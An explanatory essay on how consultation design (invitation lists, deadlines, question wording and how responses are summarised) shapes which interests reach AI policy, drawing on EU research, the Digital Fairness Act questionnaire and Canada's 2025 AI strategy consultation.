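# How the design of consultations shapes which interests reach AI policy

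## What a government consultation is and how its design can select voices

A government consultation is a request for views or evidence before a government decides a policy. Officials publish a proposal or a list of questions, set a closing date, collect the answers and write a summary. In principle, ministers then weigh that summary before deciding. Between 2024 and 2026, Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union all held consultations on artificial intelligence, on topics from national strategy to the use of copyrighted work to train AI models.

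Governments consult partly to gather evidence, because outsiders know things that officials do not. The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, gives this reason in its Better Regulation Guidelines of November 2021, the rules its staff follow when they prepare legislation. It also gives a second reason, legitimacy, since people are readier to accept and trust a policy after officials have asked for their views. Governments also consult to protect themselves politically. A ministry that consults finds out who will fight a rule, and how hard, while the rule is still easy to change.

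These reasons call for different respondents. An official who wants evidence needs to hear from the few people who understand the problem, and twenty good answers may be enough. One who wants legitimacy needs to hear from a wide range of people. One who wants early warning of trouble needs to hear from whoever could block the policy, and they tend to have direct access to the minister already. A consultation can therefore serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

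A consultation is not a vote. The European Court of Auditors' *‘Have your say!’* (2019), an audit of 26 Commission consultations, opens with one on seasonal clock changes, held in the summer of 2018, which drew 4.6 million answers, the most the Commission had ever received. That September the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, announced a proposal to end the clock changes. But the respondents were under 1% of the EU's population at the time and had selected themselves, which is why the Commission warns staff in its guidelines not to treat such answers as the view of the population. The proposal also needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the national governments, and the clocks were still changing years later. A government may also decide against most of its respondents, and sometimes it should. Yet when the auditors surveyed people who had taken part, 58% said they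 had done so to influence the legislative outcome.

### Open and targeted consultations

In an open consultation, anyone may answer, usually online. The American "request for information" and the EU's "call for evidence" are both open. In a targeted consultation, only people the government invites can take part, through task forces, workshops or expert groups. The European Commission's guidelines recommend targeted consultation for very technical initiatives of limited interest to the general public. That advice is sensible for a subject like valve tolerances but harder to apply to AI, where the answer to a technical question, such as how a company should test a model before release, may also determine who carries the risk if the test misses something.

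Targeted and open consultations both select whose views officials hear. In a targeted consultation, officials choose whom to invite, and journalists can ask for the list and critics can dispute it. The selection is harder to see in an open consultation, where officials turn nobody away but some people never hear of it, run out of time or give up partway through the questions.

Targeted consultations have nevertheless drawn sharper criticism in Brussels. In *By invitation only*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object that the European Commission's planned new rules set no transparency, balance or registration requirements for targeted consultations. The Commission does undertake to seek "a varied set of relevant stakeholders" in its April 2026 policy paper, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*,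 but this leaves the officials who draw up the invitation list to judge whether they have done so.

### Following one response

Suppose a small association of freelance translators wants to tell its government that AI tools trained on its members' work are driving down their fees. The government has just opened a consultation on AI. Officials' design choices can affect whether the association answers, what it can say, and how much of its message is included in the summary and reaches the decision-makers.

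To respond, the translators have to learn that the consultation exists and then find the time to answer. This depends mostly on whom officials invite and what deadline they set. Officials often invite people by stakeholder category, such as "industry", "civil society" or "academia", and a freelance translator fits none of these comfortably. If the announcement goes mainly to technology companies and university departments, the association may not hear of it until the last week.

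Even if a translators' group hears about a consultation in time, the questions and format can make its case harder to present. For example, officials might ask, "Which barriers to AI adoption most affect your organisation?" and supply five options. The translators' complaint is not a barrier to adoption, so they have to tick "other" and fit their case into a text box. This is an example of framing, in which the stated purpose, wording, options and question order make some answers easier to give than others. The effect is stronger when the government announces a preferred option at the outset, because the questions then tend to concern how to carry that option out, and respondents who reject it have to raise objections the form doesn't ask for.

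Someone then has to summarise several thousand responses. The translators' four pages may become "some respondents raised concerns about employment", or a line in a count, or nothing. Counting requires judgement, even though it looks clerical. The auditors' total for the Commission's 2017 consultation on the EU's agricultural policy is 63,000 responses, which excludes another 260,000 from a single comment campaign (an organised effort to get many people to send similar responses). An official could reasonably defend either including the campaign, which would make it four fifths of all responses, or excluding it and mentioning it only in brackets.

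A consultation's effect on the answers and its effect on the policy need separate evidence. Even a faithful summary may change nothing if the minister had already decided before reading it. Officials who know that a consultation drew lopsided answers can discount them, and one private meeting can outweigh a balanced set of responses.

Choices made at one stage also affect others. A short deadline keeps some people from answering and limits what others can say, because they have no time to gather data. Highly technical questions discourage people from replying, as do documents that aren't available in their language. The auditors recommended that the Commission translate the key documents of its priority consultations into all the EU's official languages.

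### A deadline at work: an invented example

In a hypothetical consultation, a proper response takes 40 hours of staff time. Forty large firms each have a policy department that can spare 40 hours a week, and 160 small groups, such as charities and local unions, can each spare 5 hours a week.

Suppose a government consults 40 firms and 160 small groups, and each response takes 40 hours to write. A firm can finish in a week, but a small group can spare only five hours a week. If the consultation closes after 4 weeks, the small groups have each done half the work and send nothing, so firms supply all the responses. If it stays open for 12 weeks, all 200 organisations have time to respond, and the firms' share falls to 20%, even though officials ask the same questions and invite the same organisations.

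The cliff stands at exactly eight weeks, because 5 hours times 8 is 40. Real life has no such cliff, and it is worth seeing which assumptions put it there. The example gives every small group identical capacity. It treats a response as all or nothing. It has everyone hear on the first day, everyone who can answer do so, and nobody join forces. Loosen only the first of these, so that the small groups' spare time is spread evenly between 0 and 10 hours a week (the average is still 5), and the cliff becomes a slope:

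| Weeks open | Firms' share, every small group with 5 hours a week | Firms' share, small groups spread from 0 to 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 43% |
| 8 | 20% | 33% |
| 12 | 20% | 27% |

Other changes affect the numbers just as much. If the small groups work in pairs, they can file 80 joint responses by week four, which cuts the firms' share to a third. If only one small group in four responds even with 12 weeks to do it, the firms still supply half, since a longer deadline gives groups time to respond but doesn't ensure that they will. Changing the format may be the most useful variation. If officials offer a short version of the questions that takes 10 hours, every small group can finish it in two weeks, so the 4-week deadline no longer limits them, though they will have said less than the firms did.

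### Biased compared with what?

The 20% figure matches the firms' share of the 200 organisations in the example, which is one standard among several. Someone who thinks that firms and small groups should have equal weight would want 50%, and would call the 12-week result biased against firms. Calling participation biased means that those who answered differ from some benchmark, and people who make the charge often forget to name it.

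In early 2026 the European Commission held a call for evidence on its own lawmaking rules, including its rules on consultation. It lasted four weeks, from 7 January to 4 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026). The Commission counted 288 submissions, of which 100 came from business associations, 65 from non-governmental organisations, 29 from EU citizens, 22 each from companies and public authorities, 12 from trade unions, 11 from academic and research institutions, 5 from environmental organisations, 4 from consumer organisations, 2 from non-EU citizens and 16 from respondents listed as "other". Business associations and companies together sent 42% of the submissions.

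The obvious benchmark for a consultation's respondents is the population. Almost everyone in the EU is a private citizen, but private citizens from the EU sent only 10% of the answers. Nearly every open consultation fails this test because, as the auditors point out, respondents select themselves. The benchmark makes most sense where a government wants to claim public backing on a question any adult can answer, such as clock changes. A government that needs to meet it should draw a random sample, by survey or by lottery.

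For most regulation, the people a policy affects are a more natural comparison, but they are hard to define. If the way the EU makes laws affects only the companies that must comply, 42% looks unremarkable, but if it also affects everyone the laws protect, then four consumer organisations were representing hundreds of millions of consumers. Counting heads also misses how strongly each person is affected, since a copyright rule for AI might cost most people nothing while a few thousand illustrators lose their living.

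If each category of respondent gets equal weight, whoever defines the categories influences the result. The Commission's list has eleven labels, of which four cover civil society (non-governmental organisations, trade unions, environmental organisations and consumer organisations) and two cover business. Equal weight for each label would give civil society 36% and business 18%. Merging the labels into broader groups would give the two equal weight, even though the responses were the same. Categories also hide disagreement. Publishers and AI developers are both "industry", but they want opposite things on copyright.

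Under the remaining benchmark, relevant expertise, the number of responses doesn't matter. A consultation meets it if no important piece of knowledge is missing, and one response can supply that piece. Academics sent only 11 of the 288 submissions, but a company lawyer who has spent twenty years applying EU directives may know more about bad drafting than most professors. Much of the detailed knowledge about the most advanced AI models is held by the companies that build them, so a consultation could draw most of its answers from the firms the government means to regulate and still meet this benchmark.

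For most AI policy, the affected population seems to be the best of the four benchmarks, even though it is hard to define, because it ties participation to who bears the consequences. Expertise is a good supplement. But when someone chooses the benchmark may matter more than which one they choose. An organiser who writes it down before the consultation opens can fail to meet it. A critic or minister who picks one after seeing the responses can nearly always find one that gives the verdict they want.

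### What the official standards require

In England the courts set the standards for consultation. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a dispute about school closures, the High Court accepted four requirements that the barrister Stephen Sedley had proposed, which lawyers now call the Gunning principles. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the results into account when it decides. The Court of Appeal held in the *Coughlan* case (1999) that a public body which chooses to consult must do so properly, even if no law required it to consult.

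The UK Supreme Court endorsed the principles in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). Haringey, a London council, had consulted residents on a plan to cut help with council tax for poorer households. The court found the consultation unlawful because its framing gave the impression that there was no alternative to the cut, when the council had considered and rejected others. English law therefore regulates what respondents can say and whether officials consider it, but does much less to regulate who responds. The courts have not fixed how many weeks a consultation must last, and none of the four principles requires that the responses be balanced.

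The Commission sets its own standards, which are more detailed. Its guidelines list five minimum requirements: clear documents, a strategy that reaches all interested parties, adequate publicity, sufficient time, and publication of the contributions and results. A public consultation with a questionnaire normally stays open for 12 weeks, and a call for evidence without one for 4. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2023), the working manual that goes with the guidelines, tells staff to write separate questions for citizens and for specialists, publish a factual summary within 8 weeks of closing, and later explain how far they took respondents' views into account. Staff do not have to reply to respondents individually. Kergueno and colleagues quote the rule that officials should seek a "whole spectrum of views" to avoid capture by particular interests. Officials may not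 check for this, as the European Court of Auditors found an internal evaluation afterwards in only 2 of the 26 consultations it examined.

These rules are changing. The European Commission's *Better regulation* web page still listed the 2021 guidelines as the current edition in August 2026, next to a toolbox dated December 2025. But in its April 2026 paper the Commission announced a new approach, effective immediately. It will try to consult the public only once on each initiative, and may cut the 12 weeks by up to six if it also consults in other ways. For urgent proposals it will in principle still issue a call for evidence, but the commissioner in charge of these rules can waive even that in exceptional circumstances. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, argues that the Commission risks making a treaty obligation discretionary. The Commission had already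 skipped public consultations on proposals it considered urgent, and the European Ombudsman (2026) examined this practice in three cases.

The Commission's case for the change is worth considering. Respondents had complained about overlapping consultations and repeated requests for the same information, which are hardest on those with the least time. In the invented example, a small group would need 16 weeks to answer two separate requests of 40 hours each, but only 8 weeks to answer a single merged one. If the merged consultation lasted only six weeks, however, the group would have 30 of the 40 hours it needs. Kergueno and colleagues report that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not finished revising its rules.

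## What studies of many consultations found

Political scientists have spent two decades counting who answers consultations, often in the EU, where the Commission and its agencies publish enough information about participants. Nearly all of this work finds associations, by comparing who took part in consultations that differed in format, subject or length. But officials pick the format to suit the subject, so if an expert group on fishing quotas attracts different people from an online questionnaire on pensions, the subject may explain the difference. To isolate the effect of a design choice, researchers would have to vary it at random across otherwise similar consultations, which those who compiled the large EU and US datasets could not do. Pollsters routinely randomize question wording, so the firmest causal evidence comes from opinion surveys.

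### Who answers

The most lopsided figures come from the EU's regulatory agencies, such as the European Banking Authority, which advise on EU law and fill in its technical detail. Beyers and Arras (2019), in *Who feeds information to regulators?*, found 413 consultations that ten agencies held in 2013 and 2014, and could identify the participants in 358. A total of 2,677 organisations took part 6,442 times. Businesses in the industry that the agency regulates supplied 58% of those participations, other businesses 14%, public authorities 12% and experts such as doctors' associations 11%. Consumer groups, environmental groups, trade unions and other non-business interests supplied 5%. They were absent from 70% of the consultations, while the regulated industry was absent from 7%.

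The share of regulated firms varied widely around these averages. They made up 86% of participants at the energy agency and 29% at the food safety agency. Beyers and Arras also warn against treating regulated firms as a bloc, since the energy figure includes both wind farms and fossil fuel producers, which have different interests. Still, a small group accounted for much of the participation. In total, 115 organisations took part in ten or more consultations, while two thirds of all participating organisations took part in only one.

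Consultations by the Commission itself look less extreme. Beyers and Arras put the non-business share in earlier studies of them at between 10% and 30%. Of the 26 consultations that the European Court of Auditors reviewed, half drew fewer than 300 responses, one drew 3, and the one on clock changes drew millions. In a small consultation, a single trade association can shift the percentages by asking thirty members to write in. Uneven participation across countries also skews the results, as when residents of Germany sent 70% of the responses on clock changes.

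### Open and closed formats

Two studies of the Commission seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether officials hear from a wider range of people when consultations are open to everyone or when officials choose the participants.

In *Countering Bias?*, Binderkrantz, Blom-Hansen and Senninger (2019) studied 368 major Commission initiatives from 2011 to 2016. They used the Commission's impact assessments, which set out a proposal's likely effects and describe whom the Commission consulted. For each consultation format, they recorded whether each kind of participant appeared.

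| Share of cases in which each group took part | Open online consultation (225 cases) | Stakeholder conference (114) | Meeting with the responsible department (175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 90% | 75% | 61% |
| National and local authorities | 92% | 82% | 66% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 66% | 51% | 34% |
| Individual citizens | 66% | 5% | 0% |
| Trade unions | 20% | 16% | 14% |

Open online consultations are the most inclusive on this measure, and their advantage held for every group except trade unions in a statistical model that controlled for policy type.

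In *Evidence from the European Commission*, Fraussen, Albareda and Braun (2021) looked at 41 EU laws passed in 2015 and 2016. The Commission used only closed tools (expert groups, workshops and hearings) for 19 of them, a mixture of open and closed tools for another 19, and open tools alone for 3, too few to analyse. Businesses and their associations made up an average of 36% of the participating organisations where officials used closed tools alone, and 61% where they added an open consultation. The gap was still 18 percentage points after adjusting for media attention, political conflict and policy area. Fraussen and colleagues concluded that closed approaches brought greater diversity.

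Binderkrantz and colleagues counted the kinds of participant a consultation reached, while Fraussen and colleagues measured the share of participants that were businesses. Suppose an open consultation draws 150 companies, one consumer group and one trade union, while an expert group seats 20 national regulators and two companies. By the first method, the open consultation is broader, because it reached three kinds of participant and the expert group only two. By the second, the open consultation is 99% business and the expert group 9%. Both scores are correct, but neither measures whether anyone read the consumer group's letter.

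In the closed formats, mostly national ministries and regulators took the place of businesses, and citizen groups were scarce whichever tools the Commission used. For the 2016 law on making public bodies' websites accessible to disabled people, 2 of the 35 organisations consulted were business groups, and the expert group consisted entirely of public bodies and institutions such as universities and hospitals. Closed tools did reduce the dominance of business, which has some value, but "greater diversity" overstates the result.

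The best evidence that format itself makes a difference comes from individual laws. For a law on selling insurance, businesses made up 77% of participants in the open consultation, 42% in a workshop and 12% in an expert group. For a law on gas appliances, they made up 81% in the open consultation and 34% in the expert group. The subject was the same within each law, which leaves the invitation list as the explanation for the gaps. However, the researchers picked these two laws as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

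Neither dataset settles whether format causes the differences, and Binderkrantz and colleagues say this about their data. They relied on the Commission's own accounts of whom it had consulted, and their two coders agreed only moderately well (0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also describe an earlier study by Rasmussen and Carroll of 220 online consultations between 2001 and 2010, in which business dominated even more than it does in the general population of EU interest groups. Like all such results, this one depends on the benchmark, and nobody knows how biased the population of interest groups itself is.

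### Subject, language and time

A controversial topic may not be enough to bring the wider public into a consultation. Røed and Hansen studied more than 350 of the Commission's online consultations to see how participation bias, particularly towards business groups, varied with an issue's salience (how prominent it is) and technical complexity. Salience reduced the bias, but only where complexity was below average. Their explanation is that a small group gains from being seen to act on an issue its members care about, but if the questions are so technical that it must pay a consultant to answer them, the gain may not justify the expense.

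AI policy is often both prominent and technical. If this finding holds there too, news coverage alone will not broaden participation in a consultation on, say, how developers should evaluate their models.

Beyers and Arras measured complexity by how hard the agency's announcement was to read, which officials control. Non-business groups made up a predicted 7% of participants when the announcement was in plain language and 2% when it was highly complex. Timing mattered about as much. In consultations seeking early policy advice, the predicted shares were 9% for non-business groups and 23% for experts, compared with 3% and 12% in consultations on putting existing law into effect. Whether the agency asked specific questions or just invited comments made no detectable difference. These are small shifts from a low base, and Beyers and Arras conclude that the design of a single consultation has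 limited impact. The agency's age, its legal duty to involve outsiders and the make-up of its advisory committee mattered more. With only ten agencies in the study, each in its own field, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of an agency's habits from those of its industry.

There is little evidence on deadlines. The only direct test among these studies is by Beyers and Arras, who included the length of each consultation as a control variable. Length averaged 80 days, ranged from 7 to 458, and had no significant relationship with the diversity of participants or with the share from outside the regulated industry. This test does not isolate the effect of a deadline, because agencies may allow more time for harder subjects, which would mask any benefit of the extra weeks. A longer deadline that brought in more firms and charities in equal proportion would also leave the shares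 unchanged.

The statistics could also hide a modest effect. The estimated effect per day is reported as 0.00, but an effect of 0.004 would also round to 0.00, and over eight extra weeks it would raise the share from outside the regulated industry from 27% to about 32%. The estimate is an average across a long range of durations, so we can't learn much from it about short deadlines, where the sharp change occurred in the invented example of firms and small groups. The auditors' sample doesn't help with short deadlines either, because they found that its timeframes met the Commission's standards. I think short deadlines probably favour well-staffed organisations, but these studies do not demonstrate it.

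### How participants rate the system

Bunea (2016), in *Designing stakeholder consultations*, looked for bias in the Commission's consultation system using the answers organisations gave when the Commission asked for their views on it. If the system favoured policy insiders, the organisations with established access to officials, they should have rated it more highly than outsiders did. Bunea found no systematic difference between the two groups. Where they did differ, insiders were more critical and more inclined to recommend changes. She took this as a sign that the system eases bias in participation and has not entrenched it.

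Bunea told a journalist in 2023 that the process performs quite well on the whole, and that citizens' preferences have "a fair chance of getting voiced, represented, and included" in the Commission's policymaking (Thompson, 2023, *Is the EU's consultation process broken?*). A 2018 ranking by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares how its members make rules, supports her assessment by placing the Commission first for engaging stakeholders. Bunea also thinks the Commission should use simpler language and advertise its consultations more widely.

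Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law who founded a group that helps civil society organisations lobby, told Thompson the opposite. He estimated that industry associations send 75% to 80% of comments, and said officials favour those comments because they contain plenty of data and use the right vocabulary. His figure is close to the 72% that regulated and other businesses together supplied in the agency study, but far above the 42% in the Commission's 2026 call for evidence on its lawmaking rules, so it is probably too high for Commission consultations in general. A Commission spokesperson replied that officials value contributions for their relevance and give no extra weight to any type of respondent.

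Bunea's finding deserves more attention than critics usually give it, since a system rigged for insiders should please those insiders. But it doesn't cover organisations that never heard of a consultation, because they couldn't rate it. The auditors' survey also leaves them out. The auditors wrote to 16,007 people who had taken part in the 26 consultations. Of these, 2,224 replied, and 65.5% of those who confirmed having taken part were satisfied or rather satisfied. So the process seems to suit most of the people who take part.

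Some participants had good reason to complain. Thompson describes a campaign in which 120,000 citizens used a platform built by campaigners to answer a Commission consultation on companies' responsibility for abuses in their supply chains. The Commission left out the main points of those responses from its factual summary. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, agreed that it should have included them and warned that the omission might discourage similar campaigns.

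### Whose comments change the rule

Influence is harder to measure than participation. US federal agencies are the best place to study it because they usually have to publish a draft rule, take comments and then issue a final version. Researchers can then check whose requests the changes match.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. The influence of business also grew as its share of the comments rose. If that is right, lopsided participation does more harm than the number of comments suggests, because each comment from the over-represented side also has more influence.

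The result contradicted earlier studies, as Yackee and Yackee acknowledged, and later work only partly supports it. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that vets agencies' regulations. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did. This fits Yackee and Yackee's result, though it concerns lobbying at a later stage and isn't an independent replication, because Susan Webb Yackee co-wrote both papers.

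Maraam Dwidar's research suggests a way around the business advantage. In *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, an interview published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, she explained that agencies do change their rules after comments from interest groups, especially when the comments come from coalitions whose members represent different kinds of people. A consumer group may therefore have more influence in such a coalition than alone.

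All of these results could have other explanations. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns aimed at American agencies, raises the possibility that groups decide when to mobilise partly by their chances of success. If companies comment most on the rules where they expect to win, their comments will precede favourable changes without causing them. An agency might also have planned a change before it asked for comments, or business letters might contain more usable evidence. Nobody assigned the commenters at random, so Yackee and Yackee's finding is an association, although a worrying one.

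### What wording does to answers

A split-ballot experiment can isolate the effect of question wording. A pollster randomly divides a sample into two halves and gives each half a different version of the same question. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold the same opinions, apart from sampling error. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points, so a much larger gap comes from the wording.

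In the classic example, from 1940, the American pollster Elmo Roper asked one national sample, "Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?" Of those with an opinion, 54% said yes. He asked a comparable sample the same question with "allow" in place of "forbid", and 75% said no. Forbidding a speech and not allowing it are logically the same, but changing the verb moved the answer by 21 points. Donald Rugg reported the result in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1941. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the test on random halves of their samples and again found a gap of more than 20 points.

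That number can't be applied directly to a consultation, because Roper interviewed members of the public, who had probably never considered the question before. A trade association arrives with a position that its members have already approved, and a different verb is unlikely to change it. Wording probably matters more for individuals who fill in a form on their own, and whose ticks officials then turn into percentages. How much more is unknown, but officials could measure it in any online consultation by showing respondents two versions of the form.

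### The Digital Fairness Act questionnaire

The European Commission consulted from 17 July to 24 October 2025 on the Digital Fairness Act, a proposed consumer law on online practices such as dark patterns. These are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Shortly before the consultation closed, Markeviciute (2025) argued in a Euronews opinion article, *Public consultation for Digital Fairness Act exposes Europe's survey sore spots*, that only people who agreed with the need for more regulation could explain themselves, because anyone who ticked "No actions are needed" got no further options and no text box. This complaint can be checked against the form.

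The European Commission's summary of the results, *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), confirms that officials put the follow-up questions on each topic only to respondents who saw a need for EU action. That action could be guidance, better enforcement of existing law or new binding rules, and a respondent who asked for any of these got further questions.

Opponents of new rules could therefore use the form to argue against them, and some did. The form completed by the retail lobby EuroCommerce, *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), has text boxes on guidance and enforcement under dark patterns, but none on binding rules. EuroCommerce filled both with long arguments that the existing law was adequate and needed better enforcement. Under influencer marketing, in a box meant for "additional or more specific actions you support", it wrote that no additional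 rules were needed. The digital rights group epicenter.works wanted more regulation, and its completed form, also titled *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), has boxes only for enforcement and binding rules under dark patterns.

The Commission also put two open questions to all respondents, whatever they had ticked. The question on how consumer law fits with other EU laws received 293 answers, 75 of them from business associations, and the request for further suggestions received 415. Respondents could also attach a document, and 223 did. A separate call for evidence received 4,325 responses.

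In one part of the form, the branching worked against the other side. When the Commission asked whether it could simplify consumer law to reduce the burden on businesses, only those who said yes got a list of measures and a box to suggest their own. The epicenter.works form jumps from question 1 of that part to question 4. The Commission seems to have followed the same rule throughout, asking people who wanted a change what it should be. That is a sensible way to collect ideas for a law, but it does little to show why someone prefers things as they are.

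Markeviciute was right about each topic but wrong about the questionnaire as a whole. Respondents who ticked "No actions are needed" on dark patterns could not give reasons there, but could do so in a general question many pages later or in an attachment. On each topic, between 4% and 8% of respondents chose that answer. On dark patterns, 97 people and organisations did.

Another flaw in the design seems more serious. Respondents who opposed EU action but wanted a text box had to tick an option that counted as support for it. The Commission reports 1,576 respondents "who believe EU action on dark patterns is needed", and EuroCommerce is evidently one of them, although it argued against new rules on dark patterns. Some of the 1,576 may have ticked the option because they agreed with it, and others only to get a text box.

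The branching also affects the percentages for later questions. On addictive design, the Commission reports that between 12% and 18% of business associations supported its measures. Those shares are based on the 57 associations that reached the question, out of 144 that took part in the consultation. Of all 144, between 5% and 7% supported the measures. The summary includes the figures needed to work this out, but a reader who remembers only the headline percentages will think business was less hostile than it was.

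The introduction leaned the same way. Before the first question, respondents read that consumers were "too often exposed" to harmful practices, at a cost of at least €7.9 billion a year. Without a split-ballot test, we can't know how many answers this changed, but it can hardly account for all of the 72% who wanted binding rules on dark patterns. The Commission excluded from that figure 1,594 responses from a comment campaign, all of which favoured binding rules. Including them would have raised the share to 85%.

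On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the act, with nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Alongside it, the Commission published a directive to simplify consumer rules, which gave respondents who had asked for lighter rules some of what they wanted. Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions. The questionnaire's contribution is unclear, because the Commission had already identified gaps in the law in an October 2024 review, nine months before it asked the public.

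## Canada's thirty-day consultation on its AI strategy, 2025

Canada's last attempt at a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025 with the larger bill that contained it (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Critics had complained that the government wrote it with too little consultation. On 26 September 2025, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced a "national sprint" to prepare a new AI strategy. Anyone could answer an online survey from 1 to 31 October. An invited task force, which grew to 28 members, would consult its own networks and report in November. Solomon planned to publish the strategy by the end of the year.

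The sprint combined an open consultation with a targeted one. Officials asked participants in both the same 26 questions, grouped under eight themes, which makes it possible to compare whom each format reached.

Solomon wrote on LinkedIn that the sprint was "open to everyone", according to Global Government Forum's *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy*. He had also said in a statement, quoted in HRD's *Feedback wanted as Canada launches AI Strategy Task Force* (2025), that the strategy would "drive economy-wide adoption and help build the strongest economy in the G7". This goal was less specific than a preferred option, but respondents knew from the start which direction the minister favoured. In *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, Teresa Scassa, a law professor who follows Canadian AI policy closely, welcomed the decision to consult but described the sprint as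 "a mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion".

### The wording of the questions

In an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025), 41 organisations and 123 individuals objected to the survey's "leading language, predetermined framing" and the priority it gave to business interests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which ran the consultation, later printed all 26 questions in its summary of the results, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), so readers can check these objections.

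Some of the questions sound promotional. Under the theme of scaling Canadian companies, officials asked, "What supports would make our champions own the podium?", a reference to Own the Podium, the programme that funds Canada's Olympic medal hopefuls. Others are neutral in tone but assume a goal, such as "What are the key barriers to AI adoption" or "How much sovereign AI compute capacity will we need". (Sovereign compute is processing power for AI that is under Canadian control.) Across the 26 questions, officials never asked whether Canada should speed up adoption or whether some uses of AI should be off limits.

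The choice of topics is weighted in the same direction. Fourteen questions concern research, adoption, commercialisation and the growth of AI companies, and three concern safety and public trust. The word "regulations" appears in one question, and no question mentions privacy, copyright, job losses, energy use or human rights.

Still, "leading" is too strong a word for most of the questions, because they did not push people towards one answer. Someone asked which "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms are needed" could reply with a long list or with "none". Respondents also answered in their own words, so the freelance translators from the first section could have written out their complaint in full under any heading.

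The survey presupposed its goals, but many respondents evidently disputed them anyway. ISED reports that respondents raised job displacement and environmental harm under the topic of adoption, the exploitation of creative workers under commercialisation, and an "AI bubble" under the growth of companies.

The wording had a clearer effect on how officials arranged the answers. ISED organised its summary by the survey's eight themes, so objections to AI as such had no chapter of their own. They appear as "concerns" at the end of passages about how to adopt or fund AI, or in a short section of overall considerations. Respondents' views on copyright are spread across several places in the summary.

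In August 2025 the digital rights group OpenMedia (2025) asked its supporters directly about the goals, listing Solomon's four priorities and asking what was missing and what the government should "protect, promote, or prevent". Of the 3,020 people who replied, 81% backed Canadian sovereignty over AI, 34% backed promoting public trust, 23% backed growing the industry and 10% backed encouraging adoption. These figures can't be taken as Canadian opinion, because the respondents were supporters of a campaign group and the invitation to say what was missing favoured their views. But the government's survey could not have produced comparable figures for any group, because officials never asked respondents to judge the priorities. A split-ballot test would have measured how much this omission affected the results, but ISED reports none.

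### The task force

ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, the official list, gives each member's jobs and assigned theme. Going by the first job listed for each person, 12 members came from companies or investment firms, 3 from organisations that promote business or start-ups, and 5 from non-profit groups, a union or a think tank. Another 7 were academics and 1 was a student. Business therefore made up 15 of the 28 members, or 54%.

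| Theme | Survey questions | Task force members | Members from business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption by industry and government | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Commercialisation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scaling companies and attracting investment | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Safe AI and public trust | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Education and skills | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 1 |

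Business people held 9 of the 10 places on adoption, commercialisation and scaling, and the tenth went to a management professor who had founded two start-up programmes. On the other five themes, business people held 6 of the 18 places. This makes some sense if members are judged on expertise, since people who have built companies know what stopped those companies growing. But whether businesses should adopt AI faster also matters to their employees, and no member assigned to adoption came from a union or an employment research centre.

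The government adjusted the task force's membership after the launch. The original list had 26 members, and Scassa noted that none was an expert on labour or the environment and that only three were assigned to the safety theme. The final list includes a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees, under education and skills. A large group of Black academics wrote to the minister and the party leaders to protest that the task force had no Black members. The government then "hurriedly" added a law student, according to Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, written after the results came out. Judging by their listed posts, nobody on the final list worked for a human rights or civil liberties organisation.

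In Canada, business had a larger share of the invited task force than of the open survey, the reverse of what Fraussen and colleagues found in Brussels. Business representatives and industry associations made up about 22% of survey participants and 54% of the task force. Fraussen and colleagues counted only organisations, whereas most of the Canadian survey's participants were individuals. Even so, the contrast suggests that closed consultations do not inherently favour or disadvantage business. Officials in Brussels mostly invited other officials, while the minister in Ottawa invited company executives.

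Members also chose whom to talk to. They were told to consult their networks, which Scassa thought sounded like "insider networking". She pointed out that conversations between private citizens would probably leave no records for the public to request under Canada's access to information law. Most of the people the 28 members consulted have not been publicly named, although the members themselves have.

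### Who filled in the survey

More than 11,300 people and organisations took part online, the most in ISED's history. Of these, 83% answered as individuals and 17% for an organisation. When ISED asked them to describe themselves, 52% chose "interested Canadians", 19% business representatives, 13% academics or researchers, 4% representatives of a government or regulator, 3% industry associations, and 2% privacy advocates or legal professionals. Almost 6% came under "other", where ISED groups members of civil society with software developers, actors and librarians, so readers cannot tell from these categories how many civil society groups replied.

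In the full summary of the consultation, 645 of the 1,860 respondents who named a sector, or 35%, were in "IT/technology/cybersecurity". ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the web page on which the government presents the results, reports that more than 11,000 Canadians shared their ideas, then lists the sectors they represented, starting with "IT/technology/cybersecurity (35%)". Readers could wrongly conclude that technology workers sent over a third of all responses.

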